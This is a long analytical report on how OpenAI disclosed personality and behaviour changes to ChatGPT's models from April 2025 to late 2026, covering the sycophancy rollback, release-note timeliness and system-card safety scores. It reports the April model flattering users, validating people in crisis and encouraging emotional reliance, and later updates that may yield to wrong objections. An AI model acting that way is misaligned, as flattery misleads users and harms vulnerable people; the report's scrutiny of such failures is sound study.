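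Lambert is more sympathetic to the decision. By his estimate, a developer checks something like hundreds of signals before a release, and here nearly all the measurable ones were good. Researchers learn to distrust a vague feeling that contradicts their data, and new models often feel a little strange. Lambert also thought the flattery was an error, and said that the people who train models' behaviour were not thinking about user retention. He said many respected people in the field believed instead that OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose and retreated only when users objected.

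The later reporting complicates this but doesn't prove intent. The trainers may not have been pursuing retention, but HH did well in the A/B tests partly because people came back to it. A company can end up with a flattering model unintentionally if it chooses between versions using a measure that flattery improves.

### What OpenAI promised on 2 May

OpenAI admitted that it "didn't proactively announce" the update because it had expected the change to be fairly subtle, and that its release notes had not contained enough information. Altman had announced the update on the day, of course, but only by saying that the personality was better. The company made these commitments:

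- **Announcements:** it would "proactively communicate" about updates to the models in ChatGPT, "whether 'subtle' or not".
- **Limitations:** when announcing incremental updates, it would include "an explanation of known limitations", as it did for major launches.
- **Grounds for blocking a launch:** it would formally treat behaviour problems, including hallucination, deception, reliability and personality, as "blocking concerns". It would act on indirect measurements or testers' impressions even if the A/B tests looked good.
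- **Sycophancy tests:** it was adding them to the deployment process.
- **Other testing:** it would give more weight to hands-on checks, improve its offline and A/B tests, and better measure whether models followed the Model Spec. "In some cases" it would also let volunteers try a model before launch.

OpenAI promised twice to announce changes, and the second promise is weaker. In its closing list of lessons, it said only that it would "try" to announce subtle changes that could meaningfully affect people's conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI would decide which changes met that standard, and it had just misjudged one. It also did not say where announcements would appear, how soon after a change it would publish them, or whether it would release the results of its new sycophancy tests. A vague entry about a better personality could arguably satisfy the commitment to announce changes, but hardly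 the commitment to also say what was wrong with the model.

The commitment on blocking launches is the most demanding, because it addresses the decision that OpenAI got wrong in April. But the company didn't say who could block a launch, or how many testers would have to raise concerns. It also didn't promise to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward.

### What the rollback restored

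OpenAI said people were now using an earlier version "with more balanced behavior". Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as the late March version, known internally as GG, and report that it was sycophantic too. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

Other evidence suggests that the March version flattered people. eWeek's *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem* blamed the 27 March update for excessive sycophancy and mentioned Reddit threads about it with thousands of upvotes. The Creative Collaboration article on annoyed users is dated 21 April, three days before the new rollout began. In One Useful Thing's *Personality and Persuasion*, Ethan Mollick compared replies from GPT-4o and o3, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, and called the difference in flattery "stark even before the change". Altman had blamed "the last couple of" updates,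 but OpenAI withdrew only one.

After the rollback, CNN reporter Anna Stewart informally tested ChatGPT by asking whether it thought she was a god. CNN (2025) reports that it allowed for a metaphorical sense but said there was no evidence that any human was literally a deity. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company, was blunter: "Nah, you're not a god". ChatGPT's answer is reassuring about one extreme question, but it is little evidence of how much the rollback improved answers to ordinary ones, particularly since, as Fortune (2025) reported, small differences in a prompt's wording can change a sycophantic model's answer.

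Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, made a more serious attempt. On 8 May, in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, Adler (2025) asked what tests for sycophancy would have shown if OpenAI had run them, and whether the rollback had solved the problem. In the post's subtitle, as recorded in Gwern's *'GPT-4 nonfiction' directory*, he called the results "extremely weird" and added that "we're a long way from making AI behave". He thought that OpenAI should certainly have had such tests, but that their absence was "only part of the story".

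A proper comparison would ask the March, April and restored versions the same questions many times and report how often each gave in to the user or praised bad work. OpenAI made this difficult by not giving the April version its own name. Lambert wanted an official identifier and had to call it "GPT-4o-new". OpenAI also seems never to have released it as a dated snapshot, so outsiders had only a few days to test it. Most of them did not know until the weekend that the model had changed.

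### Was public feedback a good enough safeguard?

Lambert thought that OpenAI "handled the response very well", and by his count the faulty version lasted about three and a half days. He also credited the company for the Model Spec, which let people see that the flattery went against OpenAI's stated intentions. OpenAI argued that its tests would never catch everything and that real-world use helps it find problems with tone and style. That is reasonable, because hundreds of millions of people will try things that a few testers won't.

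The software engineer Sean Goedecke was less reassured. He thought that people noticed because the model was "coming on too strong and breaking the illusion", and that the incentives to build sycophantic models would remain after OpenAI toned this one down. A developer that learns only from complaints could end up with a model that flatters people too gently for them to complain.

The history of the March version supports Goedecke's view. Its flattery was milder than the April update's, and OpenAI did not withdraw it despite weeks of complaints. OpenAI made it the default again after the April rollback.

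Some of the people most affected did not complain. A user who believes that a chatbot has recognised their genius has no reason to report a fault, and may well click thumbs-up. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March Altman and other leaders received a stream of puzzling emails from users who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it, and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later said that this had put the new behaviour "on our radar". The Times later found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. It did not sort them by model version, so they cannot be attributed to the April update, and some may have had little to do with flattery.

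## Did OpenAI announce later personality changes as it had promised?

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates to the models in ChatGPT and to explain their known limitations. Its first notes afterwards were encouraging. On 12 May it reported adjusting GPT-4o's system prompt to make sure the model used the image generator when someone wanted a picture, a change hardly anyone would have noticed. On 7 June it warned that a new version of its voice mode could vary oddly in pitch and sometimes made sounds resembling adverts or gibberish.

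On 13 June OpenAI listed "Known limitations" for an upgrade to ChatGPT's search, including that answers might be longer. This was the kind of warning the company had promised, since length is part of a chatbot's manner. But through October 2026 it did not add such a list to any note about its chat models' personality.

### The o4-mini update

OpenAI first disclosed an update to o4-mini, a small reasoning model, on 6 June 2025, when it announced that it was withdrawing the update. It said it had deployed the new snapshot less than a week earlier to improve the length of the model's replies, and that its automated monitoring had then detected more "content flags". Neither OpenAI's model notes nor its ChatGPT notes have an entry for the deployment.

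In its withdrawal note, OpenAI said little about the model people had been using. It didn't say whether the replies had become longer or shorter, or what the flags were for. Presumably a safety classifier was marking more messages or replies as harmful, but that is a guess.

OpenAI caught this fault within a week, apparently without users' help, so its monitoring had improved since April. But its communication had got worse, because the April note, though vague, had at least appeared on the day of the update.

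### How GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o

In its note of 7 August 2025, OpenAI presented GPT-5 as the new default for all logged-in users and did not mention GPT-4o. It told paying users that they could choose between GPT-5 and GPT-5 Thinking, from which they could have inferred that GPT-4o was gone. Five days later, OpenAI wrote that "4o is back in the model picker for all paid users by default", but free users did not get it back. OpenAI therefore announced GPT-4o's return in its notes without having announced there that it had been removed.

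OpenAI could have warned users. In the same 7 August entry, it gave 30 days' notice that it would retire Standard Voice Mode, an older way of talking to ChatGPT aloud. In September it postponed the retirement after hearing that the mode was "special to some folks".

The August entry was also misleading about GPT-5's tone. OpenAI called the model's default personality "the standard ChatGPT style", so a reader would have expected it to sound much as before. Users complained that it didn't, and by 15 August OpenAI had acknowledged feedback that GPT-5 seemed "too reserved and professional". Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) later reported that users had formed strong attachments to ChatGPT's personality and "openly rebelled" when it changed.

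OpenAI has come closest to keeping both promises in its note of 15 August, which announced the warmer GPT-5. The company described the change as subtle but still announced it, with sample phrases and a statement about its sycophancy tests. It also admitted that making a model warm without making it sycophantic was "an ongoing research challenge". This told users which fault to look out for, though it wasn't a list of known faults. Through the end of October 2026, OpenAI did not mention sycophancy in its ChatGPT notes again, although it twice announced that it had made the default model more conversational.

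OpenAI made later replacements more gradual. When it introduced GPT-5.1 on 12 November 2025, it kept the GPT-5 models available to paying users for three months so they could compare the two. By June 2026 it was describing 90 days as its general practice. GPT-4o's users got less time. OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire the model from ChatGPT, and did so on 13 February.

OpenAI published its November note on GPT-5.1 promptly, but wrote little in it about the model's manner. It called the new model's answers "smarter and more conversational" and promised that the Thinking version would use less jargon. In its GPT-5.2 note a month later, OpenAI said the new model kept the "warmer" tone introduced in GPT-5.1 Instant, though it had not used that word in the earlier note.

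### Routing and the October 2025 update

OpenAI first mentioned the routing of sensitive conversations in its release notes on 3 October 2025, when it was already changing which model received them. It had been sending parts of some conversations to reasoning models, and would now send them to an updated GPT-5 Instant.

OpenAI had described the routing publicly, in what it called "a recent blog". But someone who had chosen GPT-4o and noticed that it suddenly sounded different would more likely have checked the release notes, which didn't mention the routing in September. The October entry gives no start date and defines the affected conversations only by example, "such as those showing signs of acute distress". A user who was grieving, or angry with a parent, could not have told whether that included them.

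It is unclear how most users found out. They could have asked ChatGPT which model was active, but only those who already suspected a switch would have thought to ask. Safety routing was still in use a year later. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped automatically switching Plus and Pro subscribers to slower reasoning, but said ChatGPT could still switch models "for safety purposes".

OpenAI announced the update to GPT-5 Instant on the day its rollout began. It said the model would recognise distress more accurately, calm conversations down and direct people to crisis services where appropriate. It did not mention any remaining weaknesses, or another change that many more people might have noticed.

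That other change appears in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025. The update aimed to improve how the model handles mental health emergencies, to improve how it handles suicide and self-harm, and to discourage emotional reliance. In OpenAI's example of the third aim, a user says they prefer talking to AIs over real people. The model thanks them but says it is there to add to the good things people give them, not to replace those things.

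Someone used to a more affectionate reply could easily have taken this as a rejection. OpenAI did not explain it in the release notes for 24 days. In the later post, OpenAI also conceded that the model might, in rare cases, "not behave as intended" in conversations about suicide or self-harm. It had promised to include limitations of this sort when announcing an update.

### Cuts to thinking time

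OpenAI took 25 days to disclose that it had cut GPT-5.2's thinking time in January 2026. The delay is harder to excuse because OpenAI had handled a similar change well a few months earlier. On 17 September 2025, it let GPT-5 Thinking users choose between thinking times and made Standard the default. It explained that some users found the answers slow, and it said that the previous default for Plus subscribers had been the longer Extended setting, so anyone who wanted the old behaviour knew how to get it back.

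In January, OpenAI accidentally shortened the thinking time for the Extended setting. The affected users had asked for more thinking, and the menu still indicated that they were getting it. OpenAI didn't explain how it discovered the mistake or who noticed it first.

OpenAI made another small cut to Standard on 3 February and disclosed it the next day, in the same entry as the January changes. In that day's developer changelog, the company told API customers that GPT-5.2 now ran about 40% faster and that the "model and model weights are unchanged". ChatGPT subscribers' answers may also have arrived sooner in January, in their case because the model was thinking less, but they received no comparable statement then.

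In the February entry, OpenAI said it would continue to adjust thinking times. It promised users "clear controls" where there were meaningful trade-offs, but did not promise to announce each adjustment.

### The tone updates of 2026

The notes about tone were much more punctual. OpenAI posted one for each of these changes on the day it began:

- **22 January:** the new, more conversational system prompt for GPT-5.2 Instant.
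- **10 February:** an update to make the same model "more measured and grounded in tone" and put the most important information first.
- **3 March:** GPT-5.3 Instant, with fewer dead ends and caveats.
- **16 March:** an update to GPT-5.3 Instant that reduced teasing phrases at the end of replies.
- **5 May:** GPT-5.5 Instant, with tighter answers, fewer unnecessary follow-up questions, less formatting and fewer gratuitous emoji.
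- **28 May:** an update to GPT-5.5 Instant for more natural conversation and "fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses".
- **24 June:** another update to that model, with less templated formatting and better handling of objections.

The January note is the least useful of these for recognising a change, because "smoother and more natural" could describe most chatbots and OpenAI gave no example. But OpenAI did identify the system prompt as what it had changed, which it rarely does.

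The February update came 19 days later and seems to change direction, from conversational to measured. It may have been a correction, but OpenAI did not connect the two updates. Altman played it down as "Not a huge change", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality*. That supports OpenAI's claim to be announcing small changes as well as large ones.

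OpenAI had also promised to list limitations, but these notes show that users learned about each version's faults when it announced the fix. On 3 March it described only improvements in GPT-5.3 Instant. Thirteen days later it was reducing the model's habit of teasing users with further information. In early May it promised tighter answers and less clutter from GPT-5.5 Instant, then on 28 May released an update to reduce long and bullet-heavy answers. OpenAI may not have known about these faults at launch, and it had only promised to list limitations it knew of. But someone had probably noticed the teasing phrases and bullet points before release, since both would appear in ordinary conversations.

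In its 24 June note, OpenAI said the model should now be more willing to change its approach when a user objected to an answer, instead of giving much the same reply again. This is good if the user is right or has explained what they need, but if the user is wrong, the model may simply be giving in, which is a standard form of sycophancy. The most worrying omission is that OpenAI did not say whether it had tested for this. After April 2025, a sentence about such testing would have been more useful to users than the assurance that replies would feel "more tasteful and cohesive".

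Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) noted in May that even subtle changes to a chatbot's tone could trigger a backlash. By then OpenAI was writing about tone in some detail, but almost entirely to list improvements.

### From August 2026

On 6 August 2026 OpenAI announced an updated GPT-5.6 Sol for Plus and Pro subscribers, with "more focused answers", and said that GPT-5.6 Luna would become the default for Free and Go users that week. It did not describe Luna's manner.

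Later that month, people complained that ChatGPT had started swearing in ordinary conversations. Hi-News.ru's *ChatGPT внезапно начал материться. Что с ним произошло?* (2026) reported that the complaints coincided with the move to Luna but that OpenAI had not confirmed a connection. The Russian site also suggested another possible explanation, that new behaviour rules let the chatbot adapt more closely to the person using it. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has suddenly started dropping a lot more f-bombs lately* describes the same experience. These reports don't establish how common the swearing was or whether Luna caused it. If the August note had included a sentence about how Luna talked, it might have settled the matter.

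OpenAI brought GPT-6 to ordinary chats on 7 October. It explained that ChatGPT could now mix text with diagrams, calculators and games, and could begin answering before it had finished thinking, but it said nothing about the new model's tone. OpenAI also didn't discuss tone in the 10 to 16 November entries of *Nota Keluaran*, a newer list that combines ChatGPT and API news.

OpenAI may not have announced a more recent change. Keverenge (2026), in *ChatGPT didn't want to address users by name*, reported on 8 December that some users had found ChatGPT no longer used their names unless asked. OpenAI admitted that it had told an earlier model to use names less often and had gone too far. Its ChatGPT notes up to 30 October don't list this change, so if OpenAI made it before then, users had to discover it themselves.

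### Two incomplete lists

Whether a user could find an announcement also depended on which notes they read. As of late August 2026, OpenAI's model notes have no entries for the warmer GPT-5 of 15 August 2025, the launches of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 Instant, or the updates of 24 June and 6 August 2026. The ChatGPT notes include all six, but the o4-mini withdrawal is only in the model notes.

The model notes omit the launches of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 Instant, although they record the retirement of GPT-5.1 and two changes to the manner of GPT-5.2 Instant. Their entry for GPT-5 has no date. OpenAI measured the safety improvements of its October 2025 update against "the version of GPT-5 released on August 15", which the model notes don't list.

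The ChatGPT notes are the better record of personality changes, but those changes are hard to spot among the product news. There are sixteen entries for 29 September 2026 alone, on subjects such as subscription plans, meeting notes and code review.

Entries can also disappear from the release notes. A machine-translated Urdu edition, OpenAI's *ChatGPT — ریلیز نوٹس*, has an entry for the launch of GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026. The English notes, as they stood at the end of October, have no entry between 22 and 28 April. OpenAI must have removed or moved the original, so a gap in today's notes doesn't prove that users saw no announcement at the time.

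The dates seem reliable for most of 2026. Each time a ChatGPT note from 10 February to 6 August announced a new model for ordinary chats, OpenAI's changelog recorded a new chat model in the API on the same day. None of those changelog entries describes how the model behaved.

### Counting the notices

The table covers 18 changes between June 2025 and October 2026. These are updates to the main text models, replacements of the default model for signed-in users, and changes to routing or thinking time that could affect replies. The table leaves out changes to voice, memory, optional personality presets and the small models that take over when users reach a limit.

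"Prompt" means OpenAI posted a release note on the day of the change and named at least one difference in the model's manner that a user could look for in its replies. "Vague" means the note was on time but named no such difference. "Late" means the first release note came after the day of the change.

| Change | Notice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini reply length, around 1 June 2025 | Late | First note announced the withdrawal |
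| GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o, 7 August | Vague | New default presented as the standard style; no mention of GPT-4o |
| Warmer GPT-5, 15 August | Prompt | Sample phrases and a statement on sycophancy |
| Routing of sensitive chats, September | Late | In a blog post, but not in the notes until 3 October |
| Shorter default thinking time, 17 September | Prompt | Old and new defaults named |
| GPT-5 Instant and distress, 3 October | Prompt | New responses described, but not the change on emotional reliance |
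| GPT-5.1, 12 November | Vague | Default model only "more conversational" |
| GPT-5.2, 11 December | Prompt | Warmer tone kept; key information first |
| GPT-5.2 thinking time, 10 January 2026 | Late | Disclosed after 25 days |
| GPT-5.2 system prompt, 22 January | Vague | No recognisable difference named |
| GPT-5.2 Instant, 10 February | Prompt | More measured; key information first |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, 3 March | Prompt | Fewer caveats |
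| GPT-5.3 Instant, 16 March | Prompt | Unwanted phrases quoted |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, 5 May | Prompt | Fewer follow-up questions and emoji |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, 28 May | Prompt | Fewer long or bulleted replies |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, 24 June | Prompt | Less templated; adapts to objections |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, 6 August | Vague | Nothing on Luna's manner |
| GPT-6, 7 October | Vague | New formats, but nothing on tone |

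That makes ten prompt notices, five vague ones and three late ones. A few could reasonably be classified differently. The GPT-5.1 note would count as prompt if the promise of less jargon from the Thinking version were enough. The routing would also count as prompt if OpenAI's blog post came before the routing began and counted as a notice. The January row includes the second thinking-time cut, on 3 February 2026.

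OpenAI did much worse at disclosing limitations. None of the 18 notices lists a known weakness in how the new version talked, and only the 15 August 2025 notice discusses a risk.

The count can include only changes that OpenAI eventually disclosed, so it probably makes the company's record look better than it was. OpenAI announced every listed update to the default model's tone the day it was made. The late notices concerned an optional model, a routing rule and a thinking-time setting.

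## How long did system cards take to describe the model in use?

Since August 2025, whenever OpenAI has given ChatGPT's default model a new version number, it has published safety scores for the model by launch day. When it has updated the default without changing the number, it has published the scores 20 to 73 days after the update, or not at all. By the time these later scores appeared, OpenAI had usually replaced the updated version or was about to.

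These delays run from the start of a rollout to the first public document with that version's scores on tests of safety or manner. Scores for mathematics or coding don't count, and neither does a statement that tests went well. This measure is stricter than ordinary documentation lag, which can end with a plain release note. OpenAI described the warmer GPT-5 on the day it appeared, but nobody could tell from the word "warmer" how the model would treat someone who was becoming dependent on it.

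### GPT-4o and the Safety Evaluations Hub

GPT-4o reached ChatGPT on 13 May 2024, and OpenAI published its system card 87 days later, on 8 August. The company wrote that it evaluates new models "before deploying them", so it presumably had some unpublished results in May. OpenAI also updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT the same week it published the card, so ChatGPT users may already have been talking to a different model from the one the card described.

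OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a separate system card for any later version of GPT-4o. Its February 2025 card for GPT-4.5, another chat model, included GPT-4o's scores for comparison, but by then ChatGPT had used at least five versions under that name.

On 14 May 2025, twelve days after its long account of the sycophantic update, OpenAI launched a web page that could have solved this problem. OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025) explains that system cards give results at launch, whereas the hub would let the company share them "on an ongoing basis". Readers could pick a test and compare models. OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT the same day and referred readers to the hub for that model's detailed safety results.

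The hub covered four kinds of test: whether a model produced forbidden content, whether users could trick it into doing so, how often it got facts wrong, and which instructions it followed when they conflicted. None of these measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had just promised to test for it before each release.

eWeek reported that most of the models scored close to 0.99 out of 1 at declining harmful prompts. OpenAI calls this saturation, because once every model does nearly perfectly, a test can hardly distinguish one version from the next. The hub did list dated versions of GPT-4o separately. eWeek names one from 13 May 2024 and another from 16 August, though OpenAI's snapshot for developers that month was dated 6 August, so the second date may be a misprint. That snapshot was not the model in ChatGPT anyway.

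OpenAI promised to update the hub "periodically" but set no schedule. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* also quoted this promise. It is unclear how often OpenAI updated the hub, since only the launch edition has an established date. OpenAI published its first scores for an updated version of GPT-5 in an addendum to the system card.

### The GPT-5 version of 15 August 2025

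OpenAI made the warmer GPT-5 the default on 15 August 2025 and replaced it on 3 October, after 49 days. It published the first scores for it on 27 October, 73 days after deployment and 24 days after most people had stopped using it. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the two versions on 13 categories of forbidden content, including these:

| Test | 15 August version | 3 October version |
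|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Self-harm (instructions) | 0.805 | 0.890 |
| Self-harm (intent) | 0.874 | 0.933 |
| Extremism | 0.933 | 0.925 |

OpenAI's "not_unsafe" metric is the share of replies that a separate language model judges not to break the relevant OpenAI policy. On the emotional reliance test, about 49% of the August version's replies broke the policy, compared with about 2% of its successor's. On the mental health test, which covers signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, the figures were about 73% and 7%.

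OpenAI built these tests around hard cases in which its existing models were falling short, and it warns that the error rates are not typical of ordinary use. They therefore don't show that ChatGPT mishandled three-quarters of its conversations with people who were losing touch with reality. Such failures can be much rarer in everyday use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company reran a sample of past ChatGPT conversations with a much later model and estimated that about 0.02% of its replies would break the mental health policy. That estimate doesn't apply to the August 2025 version, for which the addendum gives no equivalent.

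Choosing test cases this way also favours the newer model. Suppose two versions each mishandle ten kinds of conversation out of a hundred, with no overlap. The first version would score zero on a test made from its own failures and the second would get full marks, although neither is better overall. OpenAI didn't say which models' failures it had used. The August version was the default for most of the time before the October update, so it may well have been one of those models.

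The emotional reliance and mental health tests did not exist in August, and OpenAI ran them on the August version later, so the scores don't show that it knowingly released a model that did badly on them. OpenAI may also have applied a standard that it had not finished writing when it trained that version, since it did not add the section on isolation and emotional reliance to its Model Spec until 27 October.

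This excuses only part of the delay. OpenAI says that two of the 13 tests were new. The other 11, including the two for self-harm, were available when the August version launched, so the company could have published those scores then.

The figures are good evidence that the August version often failed in some very difficult conversations and that its successor failed in far fewer of them. Because OpenAI did not include the cooler version of 7 August in the comparison, the figures aren't evidence that making GPT-5 warmer caused the failures. OpenAI's statement in August that the warmer version was no more sycophantic could also be true, because a reply can encourage dependence without flattering anyone.

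On a set of short factual questions, accuracy fell from 46% to 44% with the October version, and the rate of false answers rose from 49% to 52%. OpenAI had not mentioned this when it announced the update.

### Same-day cards and the updates between them

OpenAI published the *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) on 12 November, the day it launched those models. By then it had added the two new tests to its pre-release safety review.

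In offline tests, GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than the October version of GPT-5 on both mental health and emotional reliance, though still better than the August version. Early measurements from OpenAI's A/B tests with real users pointed to a slight improvement on mental health but worse performance on emotional reliance, both with low statistical confidence. The offline tests are close to a worst case, because they use very long conversations into which OpenAI has inserted bad replies from earlier models. The A/B tests record ordinary use, where bad replies are too rare for a small trial to estimate their frequency precisely.

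OpenAI deserves credit for publishing an unfavourable and uncertain result at launch. However, that day's release note left it out, even though the company had promised to include known limitations of this sort when announcing updates.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), dated 2 March, describes more exactly which model was tested. Its scores are for "the version shipped on 2/26/2026". The release notes date the launch to 3 March, so "shipped" may refer to an earlier trial with some users, or to the day OpenAI finalized the model. If it was a trial, the scores were published four days after those users got the model and a day before everyone else did.

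Because OpenAI was "continually iterating" on its models, it gave the date and took its comparison scores for older models from their latest versions at the time. The GPT-5.2 Instant scores in this card therefore presumably belong to the 10 February update, for which OpenAI had published no results. They came out 20 days after that update and one day before GPT-5.3 replaced it. The first scores for the 16 March update to GPT-5.3 Instant were apparently also comparison figures, in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), dated 4 May, one day before that model was replaced.

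In August, OpenAI put new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna into ordinary chats but kept the July versions, under the same names, in ChatGPT Work and its programming tool, Codex. A subscriber could discuss a problem with GPT-5.6 Sol in a chat, then open Codex and get a different GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card published the same day as the change, distinguishes the versions by month, which is simple and works well.

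It was less clear about the older model it compared them with, which it called "GPT-5.5 Instant June Update" without further explanation. This is almost certainly the 24 June update, but a reader could easily have mistaken it for the 28 May update, which is the nearest entry in the company's model notes because they have none for June. OpenAI published the first scores for the June version on 6 August, 43 days after releasing it and on the day it began replacing that version, and seems never to have published any for the 28 May version.

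In simulated conversations about self-harm, GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than the June version by a statistically significant margin, although OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies during trials with users.

On 7 October OpenAI brought GPT-6 to ordinary chats and published its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) the same day. Two addenda followed that month. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a new model, GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists the other as an addendum for the "October 29, 2026 Update" to GPT-6 Luna. If that update was to the Luna in ChatGPT, and if OpenAI published the addendum on the date in its title, then OpenAI promptly documented an update to free users' model that didn't change the model's name. It had not done that for any such update to the default model in the previous 14 months.

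### The lag, version by version

The table covers announced versions of ChatGPT's default text model from May 2024 to October 2026. "As comparison" means OpenAI first published the scores in a later model's card. The table omits the Luna update of 29 October because its deployment date and the product it affected are uncertain.

| Version | Deployed | First document with test results | Days between |
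|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | System card, 8 August 2024 | 87 |
| GPT-4o, five updates | August 2024 to March 2025 | None identified | – |
| GPT-4o, sycophantic update | 25 April 2025 | None identified | – |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | System card, 7 August | 0 |
| GPT-5, warmer | 15 August 2025 | Addendum, 27 October | 73 |
| GPT-5 Instant, distress update | 3 October 2025 | Addendum, 27 October | 24 |
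| GPT-5.1 Instant | 12 November 2025 | Addendum, 12 November | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 11 December 2025 | System card, 11 December | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant, new system prompt | 22 January 2026 | None identified | – |
| GPT-5.2 Instant, update | 10 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant card, 2 March (as comparison) | 20 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 3 March 2026 | System card, 2 March | 0 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, update | 16 March 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant card, 4 May (as comparison) | 49 |
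| GPT-5.5 Instant | 5 May 2026 | System card, 4 May | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, update | 28 May 2026 | None identified | – |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 24 June 2026 | August card for GPT-5.6, 6 August (as comparison) | 43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, August versions | 6 August 2026 | System card, 6 August | 0 |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna, October versions | 7 October 2026 | System card, 7 October | 0 |

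From GPT-5 onwards, all seven launches with a new version number had public scores by the first day. Of the seven updates between those launches, two have no scores, and scores for the other five were published after a median of 43 days. Among these updates, only the October 2025 version had public scores for more than a day while it was still the default, and they were available for the last 16 of its 40 days.

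Version numbers don't reliably show how much a model's manner has changed. OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer without renaming it, and its distress update changed how the model answered people in crisis. OpenAI took weeks to publish scores for both updates, but published the same kind of scores for GPT-5.1 immediately.

The 20-day and 49-day figures are the least certain, because they depend on OpenAI having tested the latest versions of its older models, which it has not always done. Its system cards from May and August 2026 both report results on HealthBench, its test of conversations about health, and all twelve figures for GPT-5.5 Instant are identical, including the average number of characters in a reply. A fresh test of the June version would almost certainly have changed at least one of them, so OpenAI must have reused the May results, even though it wrote in August that its comparison scores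 came from the latest versions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, says more cautiously that such scores "may reflect later versions".

The reuse can obscure when a model's manner changed. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's answers on HealthBench were 21% shorter than GPT-5.5 Instant's. But it had updated GPT-5.5 Instant twice since May, and one of those updates was meant to make overly long replies less common. Some of the 21% reduction may therefore have happened weeks before GPT-5.6 was released.

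### What the change logs record

The GPT-6 Astra card begins with a dated change log. On 9 September, six days after publishing the card, OpenAI clarified what its alignment tests could show. On 22 September it corrected the HealthBench scores, because it had set up the test wrongly, and added an appendix on GPT-6 Sol and Luna. A week later it added an appendix on its always-on agents. The July card for GPT-5.6 also has a change log heading, and a passage marked as added on 3 August. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from 17 November, opens with a change log too.

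The log is an improvement, because without it a reader who had quoted the old health scores could not easily have found out that they were wrong. But it records changes to the document, and none of the September entries for Astra reports a new version of the model. A reader who concluded from the log that the model had not changed would be mistaken. The 2018 proposal for model cards called instead for a statement of how each version of the model differed from the one before.

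### Do the cards describe a model's manner?

OpenAI's original GPT-5 system card had a section on sycophancy with scores for GPT-5 and GPT-4o, so the company had a test it could report when it made GPT-5 warmer eight days later. But it gave no sycophancy scores, and no measurements of warmth or tone, in the October 2025 addendum, the GPT-5.1 addendum, or the cards for GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant.

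The system cards mention tone in places. OpenAI called GPT-5.1 Instant "more conversational" in the introduction to its system card addendum, and in the GPT-5.3 Instant card it repeated the phrase about "unnecessary dead ends, caveats" from its release note. OpenAI reported no test of these descriptions in either document.

The emotional reliance score is the closest thing to a personality score in these cards, and OpenAI has improved the way it tests for emotional reliance. For GPT-5.3 Instant, it introduced simulated users who respond to what the model says, so each conversation can develop differently, and it scored every reply instead of only the last, as older tests had. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.963 on the emotional reliance version of this test, down from 0.995 for GPT-5.3 Instant, but OpenAI said the drop was not statistically significant.

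The score still counts only replies that break a policy, so it would stay the same if a model went from brisk to gushing, or the reverse, within the rules. That is reasonable for a safety test, but nearly all the changes OpenAI announced in 2026 were of this kind, such as fewer caveats, less teasing and a more measured tone.

The health results give some better evidence of the model's manner. On HealthBench, GPT-5.3 Instant was 4% better than its predecessor at expressing doubt where the facts could not be settled. OpenAI had advertised the update as reducing caveats, but this result suggests that the model had not simply become overconfident, at least about health. However, it was also 10.1% worse at asking for relevant details before referring someone for care.

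OpenAI also reports answer length, because longer answers tend to score higher on HealthBench. For GPT-5.5 Instant, these figures conflict with the release note of 5 May, in which OpenAI promised tighter answers. The model's replies averaged 1,922 characters on the main test, up from 1,724 for GPT-5.3 Instant, and 2,775 on the version for clinicians, up from 2,285. Its replies may have been shorter on other subjects. But 23 days after launch, OpenAI released the update to reduce overly long replies, which would have surprised readers of the card's health section less than readers of the note alone.

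The lengths may reflect a change that OpenAI never described. GPT-5.3 Instant's average health answer was 2,140 characters long in the March card and 1,724 in the May card, a drop of about 19%. OpenAI had revised the test in between, but that probably doesn't explain the drop, because GPT-5.2 Instant's average barely changed, from 2,101 to 2,145. The 16 March update might explain it, since it cut teasing offers of more information at the end of replies, though 400 characters is long for such an offer. OpenAI may also have changed something else about the model, or tested it with different settings.

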